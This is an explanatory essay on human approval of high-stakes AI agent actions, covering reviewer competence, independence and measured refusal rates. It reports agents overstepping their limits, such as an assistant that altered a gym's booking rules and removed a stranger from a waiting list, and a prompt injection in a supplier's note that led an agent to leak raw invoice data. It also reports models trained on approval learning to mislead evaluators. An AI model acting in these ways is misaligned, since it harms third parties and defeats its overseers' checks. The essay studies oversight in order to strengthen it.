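# Independent and competent human reviewers as a safeguard for high-stakes AI actions

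## What it means for a person to review an AI agent's action

Human review of AI actions is a safeguard in which a person examines what an AI agent is about to do and either allows or refuses it. An AI agent is a system that takes actions as well as producing text, such as running commands, moving money or changing a machine's settings. Companies and governments use human review mostly for high-stakes actions, which are those that, if wrong, would cause severe harm that is hard to undo or would harm people who did not ask for them. Whether the review protects anyone depends a good deal on the reviewer. A reviewer who cannot recognise a dangerous proposal will let it through, and one who does recognise it may still let it through if they would suffer for refusing.

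### Agents and high-stakes actions

Researchers have not agreed on what counts as an agent. The working definition in *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is an AI system with tools that let it act, for example by running code or sending messages to other agents. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) describes an agent as a language model joined to outside tools, data sources, memory and a planning process. Under either definition, an agent can do harm directly, whereas a chatbot often does harm when a person acts on what it wrote, as Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) point out in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*. Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, add that a model's authority need not match its ability, so even a weak model may hold broad credentials.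 The damage an agent can do therefore depends on its permissions as well as on how well it reasons.

Few agent actions are high-stakes. Anthropic sampled 998,481 tool calls (single uses of a tool by a model) from software that other companies had built on Claude. About 0.8% of the actions looked irreversible, and 73% of the calls showed some sign of a human in the loop. These figures are rough, because Claude classified the calls and Anthropic could not see what its customers' systems did next. "Irreversible" is also a broader category than "high-stakes". Anthropic's example of an irreversible action is sending an email to a customer. Still, 0.8% of the sample is about 8,000 actions. Nearly half of all the calls also came from software engineering, where a team can usually restore an earlier version of its work, which is harder to do in other industries.

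GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (2026) describes a minor incident in which a user in Australia asked an AI assistant to book gym classes. The assistant altered the booking system to reserve classes further ahead than the gym allowed, and it removed another customer from a waiting list. The harm was small, but it affected a stranger, the user had not approved the removal, and the assistant could not reverse it. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) responded by advising people to keep a human in place to review, approve and monitor what agents do. Earlier guidance that it issued with CISA (2026), the US cybersecurity agency, and four other national agencies had already recommended human approval wherever an error would have serious consequences. Cybersecurity Dive, a trade publication, quoted three examples from that guidance: system resets, data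 leaving a network and the deletion of critical records.

### Developer, requester and reviewer

Responsibility for an agent's action is spread over several parties. In the OpenAI white paper *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues distinguish the company that develops the model, the company that builds and runs a product on top of it, and the user who sets the goal. In their example, a user tells an agent to buy ingredients for a Japanese cheesecake, but the agent buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan, and the user notices too late for a refund. Each party can plausibly blame the others, because the model's developer could have trained it better, the product's developer could have made the agent wait for explicit approval, and the user could have chosen not to let it make purchases.

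To decide who should approve an action, it is useful to divide the parties slightly differently, into developer, requester and reviewer. The developer is the company that built the model or the agent. Sometimes these are two companies, and both want the agent to look reliable. The requester is the person or organisation on whose instruction the agent proposes the action. The reviewer is the person who may approve or refuse the action before it happens. Zhu and Cai insist on also considering the people who are affected without having delegated or operated anything.

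In most consumer products today, the person who gives an AI agent a task also reviews its actions. For example, a programmer tells an agent to tidy up a folder, then clicks "allow" when the agent needs permission to delete files. This arrangement is reasonable as long as the programmer also bears the loss if something goes wrong. It is a much weaker safeguard when the loss falls on someone else, because the reviewer already wants the result.

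### Approval, monitoring and audit

Approval before an action is one of several ways to oversee an agent. The agent proposes the action and waits for a decision. In live monitoring, the agent keeps working while a person watches and can interrupt. In an audit, someone examines the record afterwards. Officials often describe approval as having a human "in the loop" and monitoring as having a human "on the loop". Australia's Digital Transformation Agency accepts either from government bodies, but it also expects them to provide for human intervention in irreversible or high-risk actions.

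*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) divides oversight into layers. At the real-time layer, a radiologist corrects an error in one patient's AI-generated report. At the systemic layer, a designer notices over many cases that the model's accuracy is drifting and retrains it. A compliance layer enforces laws and contracts. The layers can pass information to one another. A good audit may well prevent more harm in the long run than any single correction, but it doesn't help the patient whose report was wrong. Shavit and colleagues argue that actions people can check only afterwards should be easier to reverse than actions that require approval.

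Monitoring an agent and interrupting it when needed is a persuasive alternative to approving each action while the agent is writing code. It works badly for an action that takes a second and cannot be undone, because the action is finished before the person watching can react. Anthropic found that new users of Claude Code, its programming agent, let it run without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a change in how they supervise the agent, and concludes that effective oversight means being able to step in when it matters.

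AI agent products differ in when they ask a person for approval. Staufer and colleagues documented 30 prominent agents at the end of 2025, using public information and correspondence with the companies. Three agents that programmers run from a command line asked for confirmation before editing files or executing commands. Four browser agents stopped only at high-risk steps such as logging in or paying. Five products offered a "watch mode" for critical actions. On six business platforms, agents could start on a trigger such as an incoming email and finish the job with nobody involved.

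Since then, the trend has been for agents to stop less often for approval. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that an automated check would replace most requests for approval on the company's main subscription plans from August 2026. Anthropic still recommends that users review the agent's actions themselves when it makes high-stakes changes to live infrastructure.

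### A water company

A hypothetical case illustrates the choice of reviewer. A water company supplies 200,000 people, and its operations manager has a cost-cutting target this year. The company has bought an AI agent from a software vendor. The agent reads the sensors at the treatment works and can change the settings of the dosing pumps. The manager asks it to cut spending on disinfectant, and it proposes a lower dose, starting tonight.

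This may be a good idea. The company may have been adding too much disinfectant for years, which has drawbacks such as unwanted by-products in the water. But if the dose is too low for the current state of the river or for the time water spends in the pipes, microbes will survive, and people will drink the water before laboratory results reveal the mistake. An audit would come too late, so somebody has to decide beforehand. Four people could plausibly do it.

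The night duty clerk has no stake in the dosing budget but no training in water chemistry. The vendor's engineer understands the agent and its dosing model well but works for the company that sold it. A chemist in the operations department knows the treatment plant very well but reports to the manager, who writes the chemist's appraisal and has just asked for the saving. Another equally qualified chemist works in a separate safety office that has its own head and no cost target.

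All four would satisfy a rule that requires only human approval. The manager is the requester, the vendor is the developer, and the 200,000 customers are the people who delegated nothing.

### Measuring what a reviewer does

Gaube and colleagues treat monitoring as a signal detection task, an idea from the psychology of perception. The overseer gathers cues until the evidence of a problem is strong enough to justify stepping in, and can err by missing a real problem or raising a false alarm. When the overseer's job is to approve actions, performance can be measured by how often each error occurs.

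The catch rate is the share of harmful proposals that a reviewer recognises as harmful. The stop rate is the share of harmful proposals that the reviewer refuses. The stop rate falls below the catch rate when reviewers recognise harm and approve anyway. The false alarm rate is the share of sound proposals that the reviewer refuses.

If an agent makes N proposals a year and a fraction p of them are harmful, then on average

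harmful actions let through = N × p × (1 − stop rate).

Suppose the water company's agent makes 500 proposals a year, of which 10 (2%) are harmful. In an experiment on Claude Code approvals, Anthropic's testers refused 13.6% of the dangerous commands they were shown. At that rate, a reviewer at the water company would let through about 8.6 of the 10 harmful proposals, compared with 2 at a refusal rate of 80%.

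An average of two harmful changes a year is far better than 8.6, but these are grave actions. If the reviewer has an 80% chance of stopping each of the ten harmful proposals, independently of the others, the chance of stopping all ten is 0.8^10, or about 11%. A 90% chance of a year with no harmful change would require a stop rate of about 99%. Very few people can do anything that reliably, which is a reason to keep the number of harmful proposals small.

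A better agent would do that, and in the formula, lowering p works as well as raising the stop rate. If p falls from 2% to 0.5%, even the reviewer with a 13.6% stop rate lets through only about 2.2 harmful actions a year. In practice, the two numbers probably don't change independently. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, cite research on learned carelessness: when a system works well for a long time, it becomes rational for its overseer to attend to other things. The stop rate may therefore fall as the agent improves, which would cancel part of the gain.

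False alarms matter as well, because a reviewer who refuses everything has a perfect stop rate but is useless, and people won't put up with a review that blocks too many good changes. Of the 500 proposals, 490 are sound. A reviewer who refuses 5% of those blocks about 24 or 25 good changes a year. With the 8 justified refusals, the total is about 32, so about three in four refusals would be mistakes and the operations manager would have a fair complaint.

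### Why the approval rate settles nothing

Of all these quantities, the one that companies can most easily observe is the overall share of proposals that people approve. According to Anthropic, users of Claude Code approve 97% of individual permission requests, and the company takes so high a figure as a sign that many of them click by reflex. That may well be true, but the figure alone cannot establish it. The approval rate mixes three things together:

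approval rate = p × (1 − stop rate) + (1 − p) × (1 − false alarm rate).

One observed number cannot fix three unknown ones. At the water company, with 10 harmful proposals among 500, very different reviewers produce similar or identical approval rates:

| Reviewer | Harmful refused (of 10) | Sound refused (of 490) | Approval rate | Harmful let through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Makes no mistakes | 10 | 0 | 98% | 0 |
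| Refuses 2% at random | 0.2 | 9.8 | 98% | 9.8 |
| Stops 80%, with 5% false alarms | 8 | 24.5 | 93.5% | 2 |
| Approves everything | 0 | 0 | 100% | 10 |

The faultless reviewer and the one who effectively decides at random have the same approval rate, and the reviewer who approves everything has a rate only two points higher. When most proposals are sound, good and bad review both produce a high approval rate. A low rate is no better as evidence of review quality. Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code lays out before starting work, and interprets this as closer scrutiny. People do seem to engage more with a plan than with a single command, but they may reject a plan for reasons unrelated to danger, such as that it is ugly or doesn't do what they wanted.

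Measuring the stop rate requires knowing which proposals were harmful. Ordinary records rarely include this, because the harm from an action that goes through may not appear for months. Anthropic got its 13.6% figure by deliberately showing each tester a dangerous command, and this experiment, rather than the 97% figure, is the evidence of poor review.

### Four conditions for effective oversight

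The rates measure how well a reviewer performs, but not why. Sterz and colleagues, who come from computer science, psychology, law and philosophy, took the main purpose of oversight to be reducing risk and asked what must be true of a person for oversight to achieve it. They arrived at four conditions, all of which must hold for the person to be effective.

Causal power means that the person can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. Someone who can only watch lacks it, and so does someone whose options have no effect. For example, if the water company's "refuse" button only adds a comment to a log while the pumps adjust anyway, even an expert chemist can't stop the adjustment by pressing it.

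Epistemic access means knowing enough about what the system is doing, what could go wrong, which interventions exist and what each would lead to. The reviewer needs only enough knowledge for the task. The clerk clearly lacks it, and a qualified chemist could lack it too if the screen shows the agent's summary but leaves out the river readings.

Self-control is the ability to choose any of the available options and carry it out. Severe lack of sleep can destroy it, as can work so dull that a normal person's mind wanders, such as approving pump settings at four in the morning.

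The last condition, fitting intentions, means that the person wants to reduce the risk, with proper regard for everyone else's interests. The extreme failure is ill will. Sterz and colleagues give the example of a racist who oversees a university admissions system and overrides it when it ranks applicants of colour highly. Conflicting duties are much more common. They describe a human-resources manager who must keep an AI hiring tool fair and also invite only the best candidates to interview. These duties conflict if the only way to correct unfairness is to invite some apparently weaker candidates. The chemist who reports to the operations manager faces the same kind of conflict.

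Sterz and colleagues also observe that causal power, epistemic access and self-control together make a person morally responsible for an outcome, so an effective reviewer is one who is morally responsible and has fitting intentions. This is a problem for many real arrangements. If the clerk approves a dangerous dose without any means of knowing better, then on this account the clerk was not responsible for preventing the harm, even if the company's procedures say otherwise and the company can use the clerk's signature to assign blame.

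Sterz and colleagues deliberately leave competence out of the four conditions. Being competent at a task means roughly knowing what to do and being able to do it, and the four conditions already cover both. The researchers agree that a person without the necessary competence is unlikely to be effective, if that is possible at all.

The account is convincing as conceptual analysis, and it explains why a well-meaning expert without authority fails as surely as a powerful reviewer without expertise. It is less helpful for choosing a reviewer. Words such as "sufficient" and "fitting" are deliberately vague because a factory robot and an admissions system require different things, and Sterz and colleagues leave open how much effectiveness is enough in a given setting. An employer also cannot observe a chemist's intentions, but it can check who pays the chemist, who decides on promotion and what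 happens after a refusal.

### From two ways of failing to two requirements

Johann Laux, an Oxford legal scholar and one of Gaube's co-authors, reached a shorter list in 2023 by asking how overseers go wrong. He found two main problems, lack of competence and harmful incentives. Overseers who lack competence may not understand the system, may accept its output without enough checking (automation bias), or may wrongly prefer their own judgement to that of a more accurate machine. Others face harmful incentives because they have too little time to form their own view, grow bored, or have a financial or career stake in the answer, like an outside auditor who hopes the client will rehire the firm. Both problems can affect people who shape a decision as it happens and people who review it later.

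Incentives can undermine review even when nobody intends them to. Gaube and colleagues mention productivity targets that reward staff for accepting AI outputs quickly. Sterz and colleagues note that paperwork can have a similar effect. If overseers must file a report after overriding the system but not after agreeing with it, they will not make some of the overrides they should. At the water company, that requirement would push even an honest chemist towards "approve" at the end of a long shift.

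Laux's remedy is to "institutionalise distrust", as democracies do with people in office. A constitution assumes that some office-holders will be incapable or corrupt and tries to limit the damage, and he proposes designing the overseer's role on the same assumption. He derives six principles:

- Justification: whoever relies on an overseer should be able to show that the overseer can do the job, where possible with experimental evidence.
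- Periodical mandates: outside auditors rotate, so that none becomes dependent on a client.
- Collective decisions: several people decide together, because a bad motive in one of them may be missing in the others.
- Limited competence of institutions: no single body gathers all the power to decide. ("Competence" is used here in the lawyer's sense of a remit, and has nothing to do with skill.)
- Justiciability and accountability: people whom a decision harms can complain, appeal or go to court.
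- Transparency: outsiders can see how the oversight works.

Laux wrote with public institutions in mind, so a private water company would need to adapt some of his principles. The principles can also conflict. Rotating auditors every few years helps keep them honest but gives them less time to learn a complicated system. Requiring a second signature guards against one corrupt reviewer, but Laux thinks a group of two is almost always too small to improve the quality of the judgement, and he would add a third reviewer.

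His two failings correspond to two requirements for a reviewer, competence and independence. Competence is the demonstrated ability to tell harmful proposals of a given kind from sound ones, with the information and time the job allows. Independence from a party means having nothing to gain or lose from that party by approving or refusing, and not relying on that party alone for information. Competence provides most of what Sterz and colleagues call epistemic access. Independence is a checkable proxy for what they call fitting intentions, but an imperfect one, because a chemist can be lazy despite having no ties to anybody, or brave despite being under pressure. Neither requirement covers causal power or adequate rest, so a company has to provide those separately.

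Competence and independence affect different rates. Competence determines the catch rate, which limits the stop rate because reviewers cannot deliberately refuse a danger they have not recognised. Independence from the requester determines how many of the recognised dangers they refuse. Suppose the chemist in the operations department recognises 9 of the year's 10 harmful proposals but, with the cost target in mind, approves 4 of those 9 as probably tolerable. The stop rate is 50%, and 5 harmful changes reach the pumps. A less skilled reviewer who recognises only 5 and refuses them all has the same stop rate. The company's records would look the same in both cases, but training would help only the less skilled reviewer, and the chemist would need to report to a different manager.

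Independence from the developer matters partly because it affects how many bad proposals a reviewer catches. The vendor's engineer may refuse every proposal that looks wrong and still miss those that rest on an assumption the engineer helped build into the dosing model. The chemist in the safety office comes closest to meeting both requirements but does not fully meet them, because the company that wants the saving pays the chemist's salary. If the screen shows only readings the agent selected, the chemist also depends on the agent for the facts that would show it to be wrong.

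## Why untrained reviewers are not a safeguard

Of the four people who could approve the water company's dosing changes, the night duty clerk is the cheapest and the easiest to find. The clerk has no stake in the dosing budget and would gladly refuse a change that looked wrong. The argument against relying on the clerk has three premises:

1. A review protects people only if the reviewer refuses harmful proposals more often than sound ones.
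2. Telling harmful proposals from sound ones takes knowledge of the task and of the ways in which the agent fails.
3. People without that knowledge fall back on how plausible a proposal looks, on habit or on the machine's own advice, and these are poor guides to whether it is harmful.

If all three hold, the clerk's approval adds little to the safety of the water supply, however conscientious the clerk is.

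### Refusing at random

The premise about refusal rates is a matter of arithmetic. Let p be the share of proposals that are harmful, s the stop rate and f the false alarm rate. Among the actions that the reviewer approves, the harmful share is

p(1 − s) / [p(1 − s) + (1 − p)(1 − f)].

When s equals f, this reduces to p, so the approved actions are as dangerous on average as the unreviewed ones. Suppose the clerk refuses one proposal in ten regardless of merit. Of the year's 500 proposals, the clerk approves 9 of the 10 harmful ones and 441 of the 490 sound ones, so 9 of the 450 approved proposals are harmful, which is still 2%. The clerk prevents one harmful change, but the company could get the same benefit by switching the agent off one day in ten. A review is worth paying for because of the gap between s and f.

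### What a reviewer has to know

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* lists four reasons why an agent might take a dangerous action. It may be overeager and go beyond what the user wanted. It may misjudge how much an action will affect. Someone may have planted instructions in a web page or file that the agent reads, an attack known as prompt injection. Or the agent may be pursuing a goal of its own.

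A reviewer who doesn't know about these failures will not look for them. In one of Anthropic's examples, a user told the agent to cancel a job running on a shared computer cluster. The agent searched the cluster, picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it. The command to delete a colleague's job looks just like the command to delete the user's job, so to catch the mistake, a reviewer has to know which job belongs to the user and that agents sometimes guess.

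In other cases, even an expert could not find the problem from the request alone. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who tells an agent to send only summary totals to an outside auditor. An instruction planted in a supplier's note leads the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file, and the agent then asks for permission to send that file to the auditor. The user has approved the auditor as a recipient, the agent is allowed to send files, and the file's name is ordinary. The reviewer can see the problem only by connecting the file to an earlier step and to the user's original instruction.

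Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that approving an agent's actions means assessing each one as an expert in the task would, while following a plan with many steps and remembering what the agent has already done. They also doubt that people will gain this expertise by supervising, because someone who learns a job while an agent does most of it may never develop the skill needed to correct the agent. This is a position paper, not an experiment, but it gives reason to doubt that untrained reviewers will learn on the job.

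### The Claude Code experiment

The experiment behind the 13.6% refusal rate tested whether people notice danger during ordinary approvals. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research company for a coding study. They worked in an environment built for the study, where Claude Code asked for their permission as it worked. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the research company recorded the tester's answer. Only the displayed text had changed, so approving it did no damage. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not that the evaluation was about their approvals.

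The testers refused the dangerous command in 143 of 1,053 sessions, or 14%. Anthropic's automated check blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. In 800 cases the check blocked a command that the tester had approved, and in 6 cases the tester refused one that the check allowed. Both stopped 137 commands, and neither stopped 110. With a sample this large, chance could move the testers' rate by only about two percentage points either way.

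The result has other weaknesses. The code was not the testers' own and no real project was at risk, so they may have read less carefully than people guarding their own work. Anthropic gives no examples of the commands, so outsiders cannot judge how clear the danger was, and it reports no false alarm rate for the testers. The company also published the figures to justify making the automated check its default, which lets customers run its models for longer without interruption.

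Anthropic has some evidence from real work, where users had something to lose. It had a model grade the harm in sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Among these flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a severe harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated check. Users chose their own settings, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work, but the evidence still makes it less likely that the testers failed only because nothing was at stake.

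The testers were not simply novices. Anthropic describes them as professional testers in the text of its announcement and as paid developers in a chart, but does not break down the results by experience. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that approval by whoever happens to be at the keyboard is a weak safeguard, but much weaker evidence that ignorance is the reason.

### Fatigue or lack of skill

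The testers may have stopped reading the requests, or they may have read the dangerous one and not understood it. Rest and fewer interruptions would help with the first problem, and training would help with the second.

Approval fatigue is the tendency of people who must approve many requests to stop paying close attention to them. The evidence for it in the experiment is that testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests, while the automated check's rate stayed flat. Fatigue within the session can explain this 12-point drop, but not why testers approved about 83% of dangerous commands early on. It may not explain even all of the drop, because the testers who got through 50 requests may have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start.

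The experiment also doesn't establish that lack of skill explains the 83. Some testers may have had a habit of clicking "approve" from earlier work. The study measured how often testers stopped the command, not how often they noticed a problem with it. If the researchers had asked each tester afterwards what the command would have done, they could have distinguished those who never read it from those who read it and saw nothing wrong.

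Anthropic's usage data suggest that inattention is a large part of the problem. Users approve 97% of permission requests but reject 39% of the agent's plans, so they can find fault when they are engaged. As of June 2026, 62% of users had also at some point either bypassed permission requests or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and 25% of interactive sessions began with permission requests bypassed.

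The same data give an estimate of the gap between s and f. Ordinary users refuse about 3% of all permission requests, most of which are presumably sound. If the testers refused sound requests at a similar rate, then early in a session they were between five and six times as likely to refuse a dangerous command as a sound one. After 50 requests, they were less than twice as likely. This estimate is rough because it combines data from two groups of people, but it suggests that tired reviewers were close to refusing at random.

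*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports about agents and files, and finds that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, users had switched on automatic approval to avoid answering hundreds of requests per session. In 31, some of which overlap with the 80, the request showed a command but not its effect. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but it authorises whatever code the script contains. Training would help little in either group, because users either never saw a request or saw one that omitted the command's effect.

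Fatigue and ignorance also make each other worse. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), an interview and survey study, found that how closely software practitioners watched their agents depended on how risky the task felt, how far they trusted the agent, and how much time and energy they had. Someone who cannot recognise the dangerous step has no reason to slow down there, as a practitioner who understands the task would, and spends the same few seconds on it as on everything else.

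### People without technical training

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, studied people who do not work in software. In one version of the experiment, 34 of them supervised an agent through a simulated day of email, travel and errands, allowing or denying each of its 18 actions. The tasks required 11 of these actions, and the other 7 went beyond what the user had requested. The participants allowed 94% of the required actions and 40% of the ones that went beyond the request.

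The participants' judgement varied with the action. Only 21% let the agent announce publicly that the user was travelling, while 88% let it phone the airport to confirm a flight, which is almost harmless. Excluding the phone call, the approval rate for unrequested actions falls to 32%. But about a third of the participants let the agent read private messages, and about a third let it permanently delete an old work timesheet. Judging these actions took no specialist knowledge, so untrained reviewers would find pump settings harder. However, the day was fictional, and participants might have been more careful if their own data had been at risk.

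Hossain and colleagues split 80 volunteers into four groups of 20 and gave each group a different approval screen. Every volunteer reviewed 12 proposals, half of which broke the user's instructions. Volunteers who saw a short description of the action approved 55% of the unsafe proposals. The figure was 43% when the screen added the exact details of the action, and 33% when it also included the original instruction and a full log of earlier steps. The fourth screen contained the same facts as the log but connected them into a statement of what the action would cause, and volunteers who used it approved 24%. The researchers treat the study as exploratory, and the difference between the last two screens could be due to chance.

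| Reviewers | Share of proposals that were bad | Bad proposals refused | Sound proposals refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: paid testers | one per session | 13.6% | not reported |
| Yan: people outside software | 7 of 18 | 60% | 6% |
| Hossain and colleagues: volunteers, short description | half | 45% | 8% |
| Hossain and colleagues: volunteers, connected evidence | half | 76% | 14% |

Much of what looks like incompetence is a lack of information, since better screens cut unsafe approvals by more than half without any training. But volunteers who had all the evidence still approved about a quarter of the unsafe proposals. They also rejected more of the sound ones and took about twice as long over each decision (a median of 33 seconds, up from 16).

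The table also shows far higher refusal rates in the two studies where bad proposals were common. The studies used different tasks and different people, so the rarity of bad proposals may not explain the difference. But people who see a bad proposal every minute or two have good reason to stay alert, and a reviewer at the water company would see fewer than one a month. Anthropic's experiment, where bad proposals were rare, is much closer to real high-stakes review in this respect than the other two studies are.

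*Privacy Leakage Overshadowed by Views of AI* (Zhang, Guo and Li, 2024) suggests that reviewers can accept disclosures they would themselves rate as harmful. In the study, 300 people each wrote a message, such as a reply to a friend asking about a job, and then compared it with an agent's draft that revealed something private. In the job example, the draft disclosed another candidate's traumatic experience. Only after choosing did participants see a list of the disclosures and rate how harmful each one was. Their own messages contained, on average, 15.7% of the items they rated as harmful. The messages they preferred contained 38.4%, or 55.0% if "both look good" counts as accepting the agent's draft. Only 85 of the 300 preferred their own draft and gave privacy as a reason. The participants lacked a piece of knowledge about how the system fails, namely that its drafts need to be checked for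 leaks. However, choosing between drafts is less consequential than approving an action, and the models are now old.

### Plausibility and the machine's advice

The clearest evidence on the effects of ignorance comes from people judging arguments about questions they could not answer themselves. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) gave psychology students two-choice questions about physics, probability and logic. In the first of four experiments, the students got 49% right, about the same as guessing. They then discussed five of the questions with an AI assistant secretly instructed to argue for a particular answer.

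Across the experiments, an assistant that was always wrong persuaded participants 48% of the time when they got no feedback on their answers, compared with 38% for one that was always right. When feedback came promptly, people learned to rely less on the assistant that was always wrong. But in the first experiment, students who had just seen such an assistant fail four times in a row still accepted its answer in 61% of final conversations, which concerned the questions they felt least sure about. They could tell that the assistant was often wrong, but not whether it was misleading them on purpose.

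The feedback result matters for review, even though a science quiz differs from an agent's proposal and most agents have no instructions to deceive. An approver at the water company seldom learns which approvals were wrong, so their ordinary work resembles the experiments without feedback.

People who cannot judge a claim often judge its presentation instead. The evaluators in *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) took dense text and many references as signs of a good answer, whether or not the references were credible. Training a model on human approval can make this worse. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues trained small models by a standard method that rewards answers people are likely to approve. The trained models were hardly more accurate, but in one test the share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted rose from 41% to 65%. The evaluators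 were experienced readers with three minutes per question, so ignorance alone does not explain the result. The models had learned to make errors that hurried reviewers overlook, so the more a developer trains a model on approval, the less reviewers can rely on how plausible its answers seem.

A little knowledge of AI may increase reliance on it. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023), 9,000 adults in nine countries classified pictures of aircraft as friendly or hostile and were then offered advice. The estimated chance that a person would change their answer after advice from an AI was 20% for those with the least background in AI, 25% for those with a modest background and 16% for those with the most. The differences are small, and the figures include changes from wrong answers to right ones.

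*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) repeated the test with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. The cadets changed their answers after advice 14% of the time, compared with 23%, and the paper concludes that they were less prone to accept bad advice or reject good advice. The cadets knew more about AI, but they were also better at the task, with 77% of practice aircraft correct compared with 52% for the public, and their survey took place three years later. The study therefore cannot separate knowledge of AI from skill at recognising aircraft, though this hardly matters for choosing a reviewer, since a competent one needs both.

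The public's 52% points to a deeper problem, which is that deferring to the machine is often reasonable. A person who can do no better than guess should take the advice of any system that beats guessing. A clerk who cannot evaluate a dosing change, but knows that 98% of the agent's proposals are sound, will make the fewest mistakes by approving all of them. The review is then worthless, even if the clerk is neither lazy nor gullible. Experts also approve things they shouldn't, so training doesn't cure the problem, but an expert has some basis for disagreeing.

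### Robo-signing

The reviewers in the US foreclosure scandal of 2010, which did not involve AI, were much like the clerk. In many US states, a lender needs a court's permission to take back a home. Mortgage servicers, the companies that collect payments on loans, supported their cases with affidavits in which an employee swore to personal knowledge of the debt. In 2010 the public learned that employees had signed these in bulk without looking at the files, a practice that became known as robo-signing. One employee of GMAC Mortgage testified to signing about 10,000 documents a month, or roughly one for every minute of the working day.

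Federal bank regulators, including the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, examined 14 mortgage servicers and about 2,800 foreclosure files. Their *Interagency Review of Foreclosure Policies and Practices* (2011) concluded that the people who signed affidavits often had not checked the documents and lacked the knowledge they swore they had. The examiners also criticised the servicers for inadequate staffing.

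The regulators also found that the borrowers in the files they reviewed were seriously behind on their payments, and that the servicers generally had the documents to show they could foreclose. Only a small number of foreclosures should not have gone ahead, for example because the borrower was on active military service or had filed for bankruptcy. So most of what the signers approved was sound, as expected when p is low. But the signatures were required in order to prevent the improper foreclosures, and they failed to do so. The signers were under heavy pressure to sign many files and did not know what was in them, so we can't tell from this case which mattered more. The case does show that a legal requirement for personal knowledge can become a requirement for a signature, and that this can happen at several large companies at once.

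### Why an empty review can be worse than none

A judge who received one of those affidavits had reason to think somebody had checked the debt. Without it, the judge might have asked for the payment records. A review that catches almost nothing can therefore do harm by leading other people to check less carefully.

Technology policy scholar Ben Green surveyed 41 policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) and found that they called for oversight that, on the available evidence, people cannot perform. He argued that these policies do damage by creating a false sense of security, which makes faulty algorithms look acceptable and helps agencies and vendors avoid answering for them. He proposed that an agency should have to justify using an algorithm at all and show evidence that the planned oversight works before the public has a say in whether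 to approve it.

The same thing can happen inside a company. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) points out that if human approvals are a formality, the agent has more autonomy than the company's policy states. Managers who believe the policy may then give the agent more to do.

A small increase in use can cancel the benefit of a weak review. With a stop rate of s, review reduces the number of harmful actions that get through only if the company increases the agent's proposals by a factor of less than 1/(1 − s). For the 13.6% in Anthropic's experiment, that factor is about 1.16. If having a reviewer encourages the water company to let its agent propose 16% more changes of the same kind, its customers are no safer than with no reviewer. At a stop rate of 80%, the agent could propose five times as many changes before the benefit disappeared.

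An empty review also shifts blame onto the reviewer. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish describes how a person with little control over an automated system can absorb the blame for its failure, which protects the system and the company behind it. She coined the term "moral crumple zone" for this, after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A relief valve had stuck open, but an indicator on the control panel led the operators to think it was shut, because it showed only that the signal to close had been sent. Much of the early blame nevertheless fell on the operators.

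The night clerk, who signed the record, is in a similar position. Blaming the clerk for a dangerous dose would be unjust. It would also teach the company the wrong lesson, because the company could dismiss the clerk and keep the agent and the procedure.

### Gross errors

There is good evidence that ordinary people catch errors that would look wrong to anyone. Most of Yan's participants refused to let the agent post the user's travel plans. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), a study of manipulative website designs, people supervising an agent often stopped it when it did something unexpected, such as not scrolling down to read a whole page. They avoided some of the manipulation without identifying it. Reviewers can therefore sometimes stop an agent because they feel uneasy, even if they don't recognize the problem, so their stop rate can be higher than their catch rate. However, the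 same study found that people who were busy following the agent became more vulnerable to manipulative designs elsewhere on the page.

This is a fair case for keeping users involved when an agent shops or writes emails for them, since they know best what they wanted, but it is weaker for specialised work. The clerk would probably refuse to let the agent turn the disinfectant off completely, but a fixed minimum on the pump would prevent that more reliably, without depending on the clerk's alertness. A proposal that makes people ill is more likely to be a moderate cut on a night when the river is unusually dirty, which the clerk can't tell apart from dozens of harmless cuts.

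### Juries

Jurors are laypeople too, and courts trust them with decisions about prison. The US Supreme Court has also allowed court clerks without legal training to issue some arrest warrants. Jurors seem to do reasonably well. For *The American Jury* (1966), Harry Kalven and Hans Zeisel asked American judges how they would have decided some 3,500 criminal trials, and the judges agreed with the jury in about 78% of them. A jury that agrees with a judge isn't necessarily right, but this level of agreement is far from random.

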